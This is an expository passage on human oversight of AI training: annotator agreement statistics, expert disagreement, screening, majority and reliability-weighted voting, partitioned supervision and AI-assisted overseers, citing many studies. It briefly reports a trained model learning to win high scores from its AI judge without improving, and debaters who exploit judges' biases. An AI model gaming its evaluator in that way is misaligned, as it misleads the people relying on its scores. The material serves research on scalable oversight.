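Raw agreement can be high for uninteresting reasons. If two annotators each approve 90% of answers at random, they will both approve 81% of the time and both reject 1% of the time, and so agree on 82% of answers without reading any. Researchers therefore subtract the agreement they would expect from chance:

corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

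A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative score means agreement worse than chance. Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha all measure agreement on this scale. They differ mainly in how many annotators they allow and whether ratings of 4 and 5 count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

Correcting for chance agreement can change which judgments look more reliable. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had academics read research papers and record what each one disclosed about its annotators. The readers agreed 88.7% of the time on whether a paper gave the annotators' country of origin, but their alpha, which corrects for chance, was −0.05. Hardly any paper gave the country, so two people who always answered "no" would have agreed at least as often. The readers agreed only 52.1%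 of the time on how expert the annotators were, but their alpha was 0.35, because that question had several possible answers and chance would have produced agreement of only about 26%.

Even a high corrected agreement score doesn't show that the annotators are right. In the restaurant study, Gemma's five runs agreed with one another far more closely than the people did, scoring 97 out of 100 on the easier version against 79 for the crowdworkers and 63 for the students. This higher agreement didn't make the models trained on Gemma's labels any better. Five runs of one model share its misunderstandings, so they can all agree on a wrong answer, as can five people who all trust a confident tone.

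Discussion can raise agreement in the same misleading way. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, had three language models label questions in finance, law and biomedicine, then reconsider after seeing one another's labels and reasons. Agreement rose almost to the maximum within two rounds. Accuracy also rose, but the models sometimes settled on a wrong label when one of them had started with the right one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, whether it was right or wrong.

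Low agreement is just as ambiguous. The students in the restaurant study had low agreement partly because two of them misread the instructions and marked every topic a sentence didn't mention as "neutral". Agreement dropped sharply in two separate batches, so the other students in each could probably outvote the mistake. The final labels were about as useful as the crowdworkers'.

### How often experts agree with each other

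Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether AI answers met particular criteria. Usually two physicians judged the same answer against the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas also collect figures from clinical practice showing that doctors disagree about patients too.

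| Experts and task | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Physicians judging AI answers in HealthBench | 78% of pairs |
| Pathologists reading breast biopsies | 75.3%, falling to 48% for borderline abnormal cells |
| Radiologists | roughly 60–70% |
| Clinicians diagnosing major depression in trials of a diagnostic manual | 0.28 after correction for chance |
| English teachers rating the coherence of stories | 0.14–0.17 after correction |
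| English teachers rating how likable stories were | about 0 after correction |

The HealthBench figure is less impressive after correcting for chance. The physicians judged criteria to be met in 77% of cases, so they would have agreed on about 65% of verdicts by chance. By the formula above, their corrected agreement is about 0.38.

The same 78% agreement rate gives a rough estimate of how often a single physician errs. Suppose every criterion has one right verdict and each physician gets it wrong independently at rate e. Two physicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Setting this to 78% gives an error rate of about 13%. Under the earlier rule that the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², developers would need about 1.8 times as many labels as from physicians who never erred, which is a manageable increase. The estimate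 does not hold if physicians share mistakes, which would make the true error rate higher, or if there is no single right verdict.

Replacing a few bad graders would barely reduce disagreement among physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' general strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case and the particular physician's reaction to it. When they removed the votes of the seven physicians whose grading varied most unusually, the rate of disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points.

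Some disagreement came from the questions. When a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. When the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds were no higher, perhaps because doctors know how to grade answers that acknowledge such uncertainty. Clearer cases might therefore help more than better doctors, although this factor too explains only about 3% of the variation. Physicians grading within their own specialty showed no detectable advantage, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so they could easily have missed an advantage.

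The story experiment shows some reasons experts disagree. Karpinska and colleagues brought two of the teachers together to reconsider 60 stories on which their ratings had differed most. In about a fifth of cases, a teacher disagreed with their own earlier rating because they had made a mistake the first time. In other cases, a teacher had missed a reference, or the two differed over whether slang counts as bad grammar. After talking, they agreed on 80% of the stories, and the remaining disagreements came from how strict each teacher was.

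Differences in strictness matter less than they might seem, at least for training on comparisons, because annotators only choose the better answer, and a harsh annotator and a mild one can make the same choice. The professional translators in Freitag and colleagues' study had similar workloads, yet the harshest of the six who worked from Chinese recorded 6.27 error points per passage and the mildest 3.50. The professionals' rankings of whole translation systems were steady, though their scores for individual passages matched much less closely. A developer can therefore get a dependable result from experts who often disagree by averaging their scores over many passages.

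Good instructions can also make ordinary people agree more closely than many specialists do. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) used ratings by native speakers of 47 language varieties, who judged AI answers for fluency, tone and local accuracy. The annotators came from the regions concerned, passed screening tests and worked from detailed rubrics with examples, and one or two trained experts per language gave them feedback. Their average alpha was 0.84, compared with 0.54 in an earlier multilingual dataset. Being a native speaker is an unusually common kind of domain expertise. Because the experiment combined screening, rubrics and feedback, it can't show which contributed most to the agreement.

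### Language models against crowdworkers

Language models now compete with crowdworkers on the simple tasks where crowdworkers come closest to experts. On the harder version of the restaurant review task, models trained on Gemma's labels did better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels in all four tests. On the easier version, the crowdworkers' labels gave slightly better results in three of four tests. Two of the eight tests, one on each version, may have favoured Gemma's labels because the model trained on them was also Gemma. But Gemma 3 was a modest open-weight model by 2026 standards, and stronger ones would presumably do better.

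Software was already competing with crowdworkers before chatbots were good. In the translation study, most automatic metrics, which are programs that score a translation against a reference, matched the professionals' ranking more closely than the translation competition's own human ratings did. For translations into English, those ratings came from crowdworkers who saw a reference translation instead of the Chinese original. Tseng and colleagues cite several 2023 studies in which early versions of ChatGPT outperformed experienced Mechanical Turk workers on general language tasks.

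Models did worse when compared with specialists. Tseng and colleagues tested six models on 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine, each with a label that human experts had agreed on. With a plain prompt, the best of the four models without built-in reasoning averaged 68.7% accuracy, with 86.5% on one legal dataset and 47% on the other. Asking these four models to reason step by step lowered their average accuracy, and the two reasoning models were only slightly better. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025 and have since been replaced by better ones, so current models can do at least this well.

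Models compare better with people when annotators are judged by agreement instead of against a fixed answer. On HealthBench's own measure, agreement between two physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, and agreement between physicians and GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, fell in the same range. Whitehouse and colleagues found that off-the-shelf models rated answers less reliably than the study's native speakers did, but a version of Llama 4 Scout that they trained for the task was about as reliable as those speakers.

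A model can match people on this measure and still be a poor substitute for them in training. When Whitehouse and colleagues used one of their trained judges to improve another model, the gain was 0.6 points larger when rated by AI than when rated by people on the same five-point scale. The model had partly learned to get high scores from its judge rather than to give better answers. Measuring agreement before training can't detect this, because the answers haven't yet been optimized against the judge.

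It is also getting harder to know whether a crowdworker's label is the worker's own judgment. Donhauser and colleagues forbade outside help but could not rule out that some crowdworkers and students had used language models anyway. If some did, a comparison between people and models is partly a comparison between models.

### How often papers say who their annotators were

Readers need to know who made a set of labels to judge how far to trust them, but for a long time many researchers didn't report this. Karpinska and colleagues surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used Mechanical Turk to evaluate stories, jokes and similar text. Worker qualifications were missing from 32 of the papers, and the number of people who rated each item was missing from 14.

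Kunilovskaya and colleagues did a much larger survey of 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025. They count annotators' expertise as reported for 86.5% of tasks, but that includes 1,061 tasks that needed no special knowledge, such as rating whether a headline is attractive. Of the other 1,606 tasks, 361 (22%) had no statement of expertise. That share fell from 34% in 2018–2021 to 20% in 2022–2025.

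Between the same two periods, the share of tasks given only to crowdworkers also fell from 47% to 25%, while the share with highly expert annotators rose from 19% to 37%. Researchers mentioned training for only 18.7% of tasks overall, even though practice may explain much of the teachers' advantage over crowdworkers.

These figures are approximate. Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers that mentioned human annotation in their titles or abstracts, which probably favours papers that report it carefully. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details, and its labels for expertise matched the academics' final labels only 53% of the time, about as often as the academics had matched each other. Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "expert" loosely. In the studies above, it covers a PhD student who knew the labelling rules, teachers with a certificate in English, professional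 translators and practising physicians.

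## Selecting, training and combining overseers

A developer who advertises for experts may therefore get applicants of very different ability. The developer can test applicants before hiring, teach those it hires, and combine several people's votes on each question. Testing helps only if some applicants are better than others, and voting helps only if people make different mistakes. If the whole group were bookkeepers who found answer A convincing, testing and voting would not correct their answer to the simvastatin question, though teaching might.

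### Screening tests and credentials

To build InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by how often their labels matched the researchers' own. Longer tests of this kind are more reliable. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants pick the better of two answers 90% of the time and the other 800 do so 60% of the time. A ten-question test with a pass mark of eight would admit about 186 of the skilled applicants and 134 of the others, so roughly two in five of those who passed would be weak. A 40-question test with a pass mark of 32 would admit about 197 skilled applicants and only five others. But the developer would need 40 questions with trustworthy answers, which are scarcest in the subjects where good overseers matter most.

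Asking applicants about their expertise is cheaper, but their answers can be nearly useless. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people to label 48 Reddit comments each, deciding whether "they" referred to a group, one particular person, or anyone of a certain kind (as in "if a customer calls, tell them to wait").

| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who declared skills in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
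| Other crowdworkers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with good results in linguistics | 7 | 80.8% |

The crowdworkers who claimed expertise did no better than those who didn't, partly because the form was ambiguous. The platform, Prolific, offered "English language" and "English literature" as categories. Hartmann assumed that "English language" meant linguistics, but a native speaker with no training in linguistics could tick it in good faith. The students did better, but there were only seven of them and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two of them had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English.

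Hartmann then tried selecting people by performance. Each set of 48 comments included four that readers could settle only by opening the original Reddit thread. Hartmann took the students and the self-declared experts, dropped anyone who scored below chance on those four, and kept the more accurate half of the rest. The remaining 20 people, 18 of them crowdworkers, averaged 78.5%. That figure overstates how well the method works, because Hartmann used the same answers to choose people and to score them. Four questions are also a crude filter, since someone who gets such questions right 70% of the time would still score below chance about one time in twelve.

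A verified credential is better than a self-reported one, but it records what someone has studied or done before, and overseers can fail for other reasons. In the experiment by Karpinska and colleagues, for example, the crowdworkers who rated stories without reading them had good approval records on Mechanical Turk.

Screening people by their agreement with researchers can also fail, because the researchers may be wrong. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) had ten Mechanical Turk workers label each of 177 uses of the word "president" by meaning. The majority differed from the expert label on only one sentence, where the expert label wrongly classed the president of Egypt as the head of a company. A screening test that included this sentence would have marked nine of the ten workers wrong for a correct answer. The labelling instructions can also be at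 fault. Hartmann's annotators were told to label "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many reasoned that a statement about everyone is a general one and labelled it as general. Hartmann concluded that the scheme needed revising, but a strict agreement test would have removed the annotators who revealed the problem.

### The search for superjudges

Screening tests mainly remove weak applicants. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell propose looking for people so good at judging arguments that developers could be confident in an AI system trained on their decisions. They call them superjudges, after the superforecasters of Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which asked volunteers to estimate the probabilities of world events.

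As Irving and Askell summarise that research, some amateurs forecast much better than their peers and better than many professionals. They kept their lead for years, which is strong evidence that it was not luck. They succeeded by using particular methods and habits of thought, and they did even better with careful practice and when they worked in teams. If judging arguments is like forecasting, a developer should be able to find a small group of excellent judges and teach others some of what they do.

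The analogy between judges and forecasters is weakest on scoring. An election forecast can be checked on a known date, so researchers can rank forecasters by their results. But developers want superjudges for questions nobody has the answer to. Irving and Askell suggest starting with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judges do not, such as a settled point in physics. Ranking judges this way is useful only if judging skill carries over to other subjects. Irving and Askell would also like filters that don't need an answer key, such as comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges or of people who had more time to think. They are not sure that good filters exist. Comparison with other judges could easily favour people who make the same mistakes as the majority.

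Luck is an easier problem to deal with. If 1,000 people guessed the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, about six would get at least 16 right, so researchers would have to test the apparent superjudges again on new questions. A convincing result would look like the long record of the superforecasters.

Superforecasters also never faced an opponent. An election's result doesn't depend on who is predicting it, whereas a model that learns from a judge's decisions will produce whatever that judge tends to reward. Irving and Askell therefore say experimenters should test judges against practised debaters, since a lie that fails for a beginner may work for someone more skilled. The forecasting research is good evidence that people differ in judgement and can improve, but it provides little evidence about whether a superjudge would stay accurate against such opponents.

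### What feedback and practice change

Forecasting research also suggests that training helps. Irving and Askell report that a brief course in probability improved people's forecasts and that the benefit was still measurable one to two years later. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) applies the same idea to AI training. It recommends choosing skilled judges with no expertise in the subject, training them in calibration, and giving them continuous feedback on a wide variety of questions.

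Annotation work offers some direct evidence about feedback. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators for about a year as they wrote test conversations for a chatbot that looks up passages before it answers. The annotators had to ask hard questions, judge which passages were relevant, and correct the chatbot's answers so that the passages supported them. Seven annotators worked at IBM, like the researchers, and could message or video-call them. The other 40 worked for an outside company, whose representative relayed all instructions, questions and feedback.

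Both groups began by writing conversations that were too easy. The researchers explained the problem, improved the instructions with worked examples, and added hints and a checklist to the software.

| Average per conversation | External, pilot | Internal, pilot | External, later | Internal, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Chatbot answers the annotator corrected | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
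| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

The two groups started out alike and ended far apart. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute this to the closer contact, but much of the gap comes from the length of the conversations. The share of the chatbot's answers that annotators corrected rose from about 40% to 92% in the internal group and from 28% to 71% in the external group. On that measure, feedback through an intermediary produced most of the improvement that direct feedback did. The external figures also leave out the 309 of 800 conversations that the outside company had already rejected.

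A later review accepted 87% of the internal group's conversations, 69% of the external group's and 72% of those written by a language model. The internal annotators did the reviewing, so they may have favoured their own work. IBM paid its own annotators by the hour and the external ones for each accepted conversation, which rewarded speed. Most of the internal annotators had at least five years' experience, while two-thirds of the external annotators who answered a survey had less than three. The study can't separate the effect of feedback from these differences.

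A survey by Rosenthal and colleagues provides a hint that practice without good feedback can leave an error in place. It asked annotators to list the steps of the task in order. All seven internal annotators gave the right order. Of the ten external annotators who had each written more than 100 conversations, three got it wrong, as did some people who rated their understanding of the technology highly. This suggests that the bookkeepers would learn more from answering a few questions with a doctor's corrections than from answering many without.

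### Majority votes

A vote can be more accurate than any of the people who take part in it. In the 18th century the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when this happens. Suppose five annotators choose between two answers, each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right, which has probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

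The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four annotators are right. If p is 70%, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, and the majority is right 84% of the time. If p is 45%, they are 0.276, 0.113 and 0.018, and the majority is right only 41% of the time. With 25 voters, the majority is right 98% of the time in the first case and 31% in the second. Voting therefore magnifies a group's existing tendency to be right or wrong, and Irving and Askell make the same point about panels of debate judges.

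Condorcet's assumption that mistakes are independent rarely holds. Suppose the five annotators are right 70% of the time on average, but they all get the same fifth of the questions wrong. They must then be right 87.5% of the time on the other questions. The majority gets 98% of those right and none of the rest, for a total of 79%. Adding more annotators like these could not raise the total above 80%.

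On the pronoun labels, the 41 self-declared experts and seven students averaged about 70% accuracy, but Hartmann found that their majority vote was right on 86.2% of the comments. The 20 best performers averaged only 78.5%, and identifying them required an answer key, which voting did not. Roughly ten people voted on a typical comment, and ten independent voters with 70% accuracy would have been right more than 90% of the time, so some of the mistakes were evidently shared, such as those over "everyone" and "no one". The vote was also less accurate than the best single annotator, who scored 95.7%, and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, which scored 94.5%.

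Snow and colleagues measured how many crowdworkers it takes to replace an expert. They had ten people rate 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions and rate how positive or negative each headline was. They averaged the ratings of two workers, three workers and so on, and checked how closely each average correlated with the ratings of a panel of experts. On average, four crowdworkers matched one expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but it took seven for joy and nine for surprise. For fear, even ten crowdworkers fell slightly short, with a correlation of 0.69 compared with the expert's 0.71.

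Using four non-experts in place of one expert was still cheaper, since all 7,000 ratings cost $2.00. But that ratio comes from a task almost anyone can do, and Snow and colleagues deliberately chose tasks they expected to come naturally to non-experts. If most bookkeepers prefer the wrong answer to the simvastatin question, adding more bookkeepers will not make their combined judgment match an expert's.

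### Weighting annotators by reliability

A simple majority gives every vote the same weight. Suppose a doctor is right about drug questions 90% of the time, two bookkeepers are each right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of the three is right 79% of the time, so the doctor alone would do better. The best rule multiplies together the odds that each person on a side is right, then picks the side with the larger product. The doctor's odds are 9 to 1 and each bookkeeper's are 1.5 to 1. If the doctor chooses B and both bookkeepers choose A, the odds in favour of B are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, so the rule sides with the doctor even when both bookkeepers disagree.

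A developer often doesn't know these accuracies. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate them from the votes alone. The method first treats the majority answer to each question as provisionally correct. It then tabulates each annotator's errors by counting how often they give each label when the provisional answer is A, when it is B and so on. It uses these tables to recalculate the probable answer to every question, giving reliable annotators more weight. It then updates the tables and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

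This can work because accurate people tend to agree with everyone a little more often. The doctor in the example would agree with each bookkeeper on 58% of questions, while the bookkeepers would agree with each other on only 52%. Over thousands of questions, that difference identifies the doctor. But if both bookkeepers are swayed by the same confident tone, they will agree with each other more often than with the doctor. The method will then rate the doctor as unreliable and give the doctor's votes less weight than a simple majority would.

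Dawid and Skene's method settles the answers first, and the developer trains a model on them afterwards. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, combine the two steps. Their method assumes that an annotator either follows the right answer or guesses, and it gives annotator i a score βᵢ between 0 and 1 for how often they do the former. If a question has K options, the probability that annotator i chooses option y is

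βᵢ × (the model's probability for y) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

Training adjusts the model and all the β scores together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. If an annotator's β is close to 0, the first term nearly vanishes and their labels hardly affect the model. The method also works when voting is impossible because each question has only one label.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this by training versions of Flan-T5, an older Google language model, on crowd labels from real projects. For each dataset they built a pool from the annotators who agreed most and least with the reference labels, so the differences in skill are larger than a developer would normally see. The table shows test accuracy for the medium-sized model when every question kept all its labels.

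| Task | All labels, unweighted | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

On the first three tasks, weighting people's votes by their reliability worked better than a simple majority vote, by nearly nine points on personal attacks. Weighting did not help on the emotion task, because the labels came from trained raters of similar quality.

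In the same study, Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated what can happen when most annotators are wrong in the same way. On a two-option test of everyday physical knowledge, one simulated annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time, so only 37% of the labels were correct. The largest model scored 26% after ordinary training and 76% with REALM, close to the 78% it reached with perfect labels. The labels alone were not enough to identify the annotator who disagreed with the other two as the reliable one. Most likely, the model had already learned a good deal about the subject and so assigned a higher probability to that annotator's labels. In the same way, a model trained on text about simvastatin might favor the doctor's view, but it would favor the bookkeepers' view if it had learned their misconception.

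Weighting votes can also help panels of debate judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), weighted voting raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

### Specialists who only rule answers out

Some questions cross so many fields that no available expert can answer them, and a vote among people who don't know would be pointless. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use the fact that specialists can often rule out wrong answers. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart.

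A model might have to decide whether each patient's chest pain comes from the heart, the lungs, the stomach or the muscles. The developer has four specialists, one for each option, and for each patient asks one of them, picked at random, whether the cause lies in their field. A "yes" identifies the cause, while a "no" only rules out one option, though it still reveals a mistake if the model chose that option.

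The developer wants to know the model's accuracy, A, and can observe q, the share of "no" cases in which the model avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. If the model is right, it always avoids that option, since specialists rule out only wrong ones. If the model is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the random choice of specialist makes each of those equally likely to be the one ruled out. The model therefore avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Putting the two cases together,

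q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1)

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose the developer asks about 800 patients and gets 200 "yes" answers and 600 "no" answers. In 60 of the 600, the model had chosen the option that the specialist ruled out. Then q is 0.9, and A is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Estimating the mistakes directly gives the same result. With three wrong options, a random specialist catches one mistake in three, so 60 caught mistakes imply about 180 in all, which is 30% of 600.

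The estimate is less precise than one from full answers because it scales up a small count. Yin and colleagues show that with K options and a model accuracy of A, it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A "no" answers to match the precision of one full answer. In this example it takes 3.9, and the estimate from the 600 "no" answers has a typical error of 3.7 percentage points. Adding the 200 "yes" answers, with more weight on whichever estimate is more precise, reduces the error to 2.4 points. The method needs far more answers when there are many options and the model is often wrong. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it takes 71 "no" answers to match one full answer.

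In tests on existing benchmarks, the estimates behaved as the formula predicts. On medical exam questions, estimates from 300 "no" labels put a small OpenAI model's accuracy at 92.67% on average, compared with 92.66% from the full answer key. On Japanese financial reports, where the model had to pick one of 16 industries, full labels gave 19% and "no" labels gave 11%, with a typical error of 16 points. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to choose among automatically generated designs for AI agents, and the chosen designs beat hand-made ones on three benchmarks. They tried two versions of the score in each search and reported whichever did better, which probably overstates the result slightly.

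Yin and colleagues ran these tests without specialists. They generated the "no" labels from the known answers, so every label was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If specialists in the chest-pain example wrongly ruled out the model's correct diagnosis for ten patients, the count of apparent mistakes would rise from 60 to 70 and the estimated accuracy would fall from 70% to 65%. Cases on the border between two fields seem especially risky, because each specialist might assume that the problem belongs to the other. The method also needs a fixed list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be put in this form, such as finding the source of a software fault, where each team of engineers can rule out its own component.

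Partitioned supervision requires overseers to have expertise in a narrow domain and to be well calibrated near the limits of that expertise. No overseer has to understand the whole question, so it is one of the few ways to check a model on questions that are beyond every individual overseer. However, it measures how often the model is right overall, and usually doesn't show what the correct answer to a particular question is.

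### Skill and representativeness

Selecting and weighting overseers also changes whose preferences a model learns. If 40% of one group and 20% of another pass a screening test, an evenly split pool of applicants produces a workforce with twice as many people from the first group. This does no harm if the job is to spot drug interactions, but it matters if the same people later decide whether a joke is offensive or how bluntly a chatbot should talk about death.

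Developers can introduce such a filter for sensible reasons. Hartmann recruited only women aged 20 to 27, because earlier research had found that young women lead changes in language and are more likely to use "they" for one person. That is a reasonable way to find people who can label pronouns, but a chatbot trained on the same group's tastes might not suit other people. Testing whether candidates agree with researchers carries a similar risk, because on questions of taste it selects people who think like the researchers.

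Weighting by reliability can do the same thing less visibly. REALM treats disagreement with the emerging consensus as a sign of a poor annotator. If one community finds a comment insulting and another finds it harmless, this would reduce the smaller community's influence. Ghiasvand and colleagues restrict their method to cases where there is a correct label to recover, and they contrast it with research that treats disagreement as information worth keeping. Rosenthal and colleagues describe an AI safety case in which experts and a more varied crowd disagreed about which chatbot conversations were safe. The researchers in that case argued that neither group was less accurate. The experts knew the institution's policies, and the crowd brought views from different social and cultural backgrounds.

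One reply is that an unfiltered crowd isn't representative either. People who click through questions without reading them express no values, and people who fall for a persuasive falsehood express a preference they would reject if they knew the facts. The people who sign up for an annotation platform are also an unusual sample of the public. These are good reasons to remove careless annotators, but weaker reasons to keep only the top few per cent, as a search for superjudges would. Irving and Askell accept that researchers may drop people who give poor data, but warn that they should carefully check any filter for the bias it introduces.

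In one such check on InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of contractors who had not taken the screening test or supplied any training data. This group liked the model's answers about as much as the first group did. The result is mildly reassuring, although the second group came from the same suppliers and may have had much in common with the first.

Diversity can also improve accuracy, because people from similar backgrounds are more likely to make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that varied juries could make judge hacking harder, presumably because an argument that exploits one person's bias may fail with another.

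A developer can also select for skill within each group and then restore the original balance. In the example with the two pass rates, counting each vote from the second group twice would make the groups equal again. The people who passed may still differ from the rest of their group, for instance in education. Another option is to have people who pass a demanding test judge facts and a broad sample of the public judge tone and values, though this is harder when a single comparison between two answers involves both. Jury learning, a method that Ghiasvand and colleagues describe, keeps the annotators' views separate. The developer must still choose which mixture of people the model's judgements should reflect, but can do so when the model is in use.

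## What AI assistance adds to an overseer's skill

Selection and voting can only draw on what someone in the group already knows. If no bookkeeper on a panel knows how simvastatin and clarithromycin interact, an AI system might supply the missing fact. A bookkeeper could ask a chat assistant what the enzyme does and how long the antibiotic blocks it, or a second model, called a critic, could point out what is wrong with answer A's advice.

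With a chat assistant, the overseer has to think of the right questions and notice when the replies conflict. A critic model searches for flaws, and the overseer decides whether each objection is sound. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) assumes that judging an objection is easier than finding one, just as confirming a bug in a program is easier than finding it. Either kind of assistant can mislead the overseer, because it may share the mistakes of the model being judged.

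### Why assistance has to beat deference

An overseer can always accept the model's answer. Assistance therefore improves accuracy only if the person and the model together do better than the model alone. Comparing assisted with unassisted people can't show this, because a weak overseer who copies a strong model will also improve.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about drugs correctly, and a bookkeeper who has never studied pharmacology reviews all the answers with an assistant's help. The bookkeeper catches 60 of the 100 wrong answers but also overrules 135 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 900 − 135 + 60 = 825 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 90% to 82.5%. A doctor who caught the same 60 errors but overruled only 18 right answers would raise accuracy to 94.2%.

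In general, if the model is right with probability m, and the overseer overrules a share w of its right answers and a share c of its wrong ones, the accuracy of the pair is

m(1 − w) + (1 − m)c

This is higher than m only if c/w is greater than m/(1 − m). If the model is right 90% of the time, the overseer must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, and if it is right 99% of the time, more than 99 times as likely. An overseer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from raising accuracy to lowering it as the model improves.

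An overseer who rejects several harmless answers but stops one dangerous one may be worth having despite lower accuracy. Always deferring to the model also defeats the purpose of oversight, because labels that repeat the model's answers can't correct it.

### Questioning a chat assistant

In the trial by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model beat the model alone. The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited two groups of five people and paid them at least $20 an hour. One group answered four-option questions from MMLU, a collection of practice exams from school to professional level. The other answered the timed questions about stories, from a reading test called QuALITY. Everyone answered 100 questions with the assistant and then 100 others without it, and nobody could search the web. The assistant was an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters, which is weak by 2026 standards.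 The results cover the four people in each group who counted as non-experts.

| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

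Without human help, the model did best when it reasoned through each question 20 times and a reward model picked the best attempt. People working with the model still scored about ten points higher on both tasks. The combined vote gave more weight to people who were more confident.

On exam questions, participants said it helped to ask the model for definitions and facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not sway them. They also asked about each option separately, clearing the chat in between, to check whether the model's answers contradicted each other. They came to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked it up. These tactics don't take domain expertise, so they are a fair example of skill at judging.

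These skills didn't protect people from overconfidence. On exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the assistant. When the combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed (99%), it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept plausible false claims, and they considered the method too weak for high-stakes use. They also told participants the right answer after every question, which helped participants find good tactics but would be impossible where nobody knows the answer.

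### What people contributed to the pair

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest a less encouraging explanation of the exam result: participants often answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Their reanalysis of the conversations found that people who ended up with the right answer had taken 4.5 turns on average, while those who ended up wrong had taken 5.6. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

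That strategy alone could account for the gain. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score 57%, as the participants did without help. If they replace their guesses with the answers of a model that is right on 57% of those questions, they will score 76%, almost exactly the assisted result. They don't have to spot any of the model's mistakes to do this. The gain comes from people knowing answers that the model gets wrong, and it shrinks as models get more answers right.

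The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People would probably talk longer about harder questions whatever their strategy, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between how long people talked and their accuracy on the reading task.

They then ran two experiments on topics where participants would have little knowledge to add: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two options. The model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

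In the first experiment, 192 people from Prolific each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, without using the web. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers. In the second, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

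| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone, both experiments | 75% |
| First experiment, before the chat | 55% |
| First experiment, after the chat | 69% |
| First experiment, after the chat and arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Second experiment, GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% |
| Second experiment, the same with suggested research questions | 73% |
| Second experiment, web research only (10 people) | 73% |

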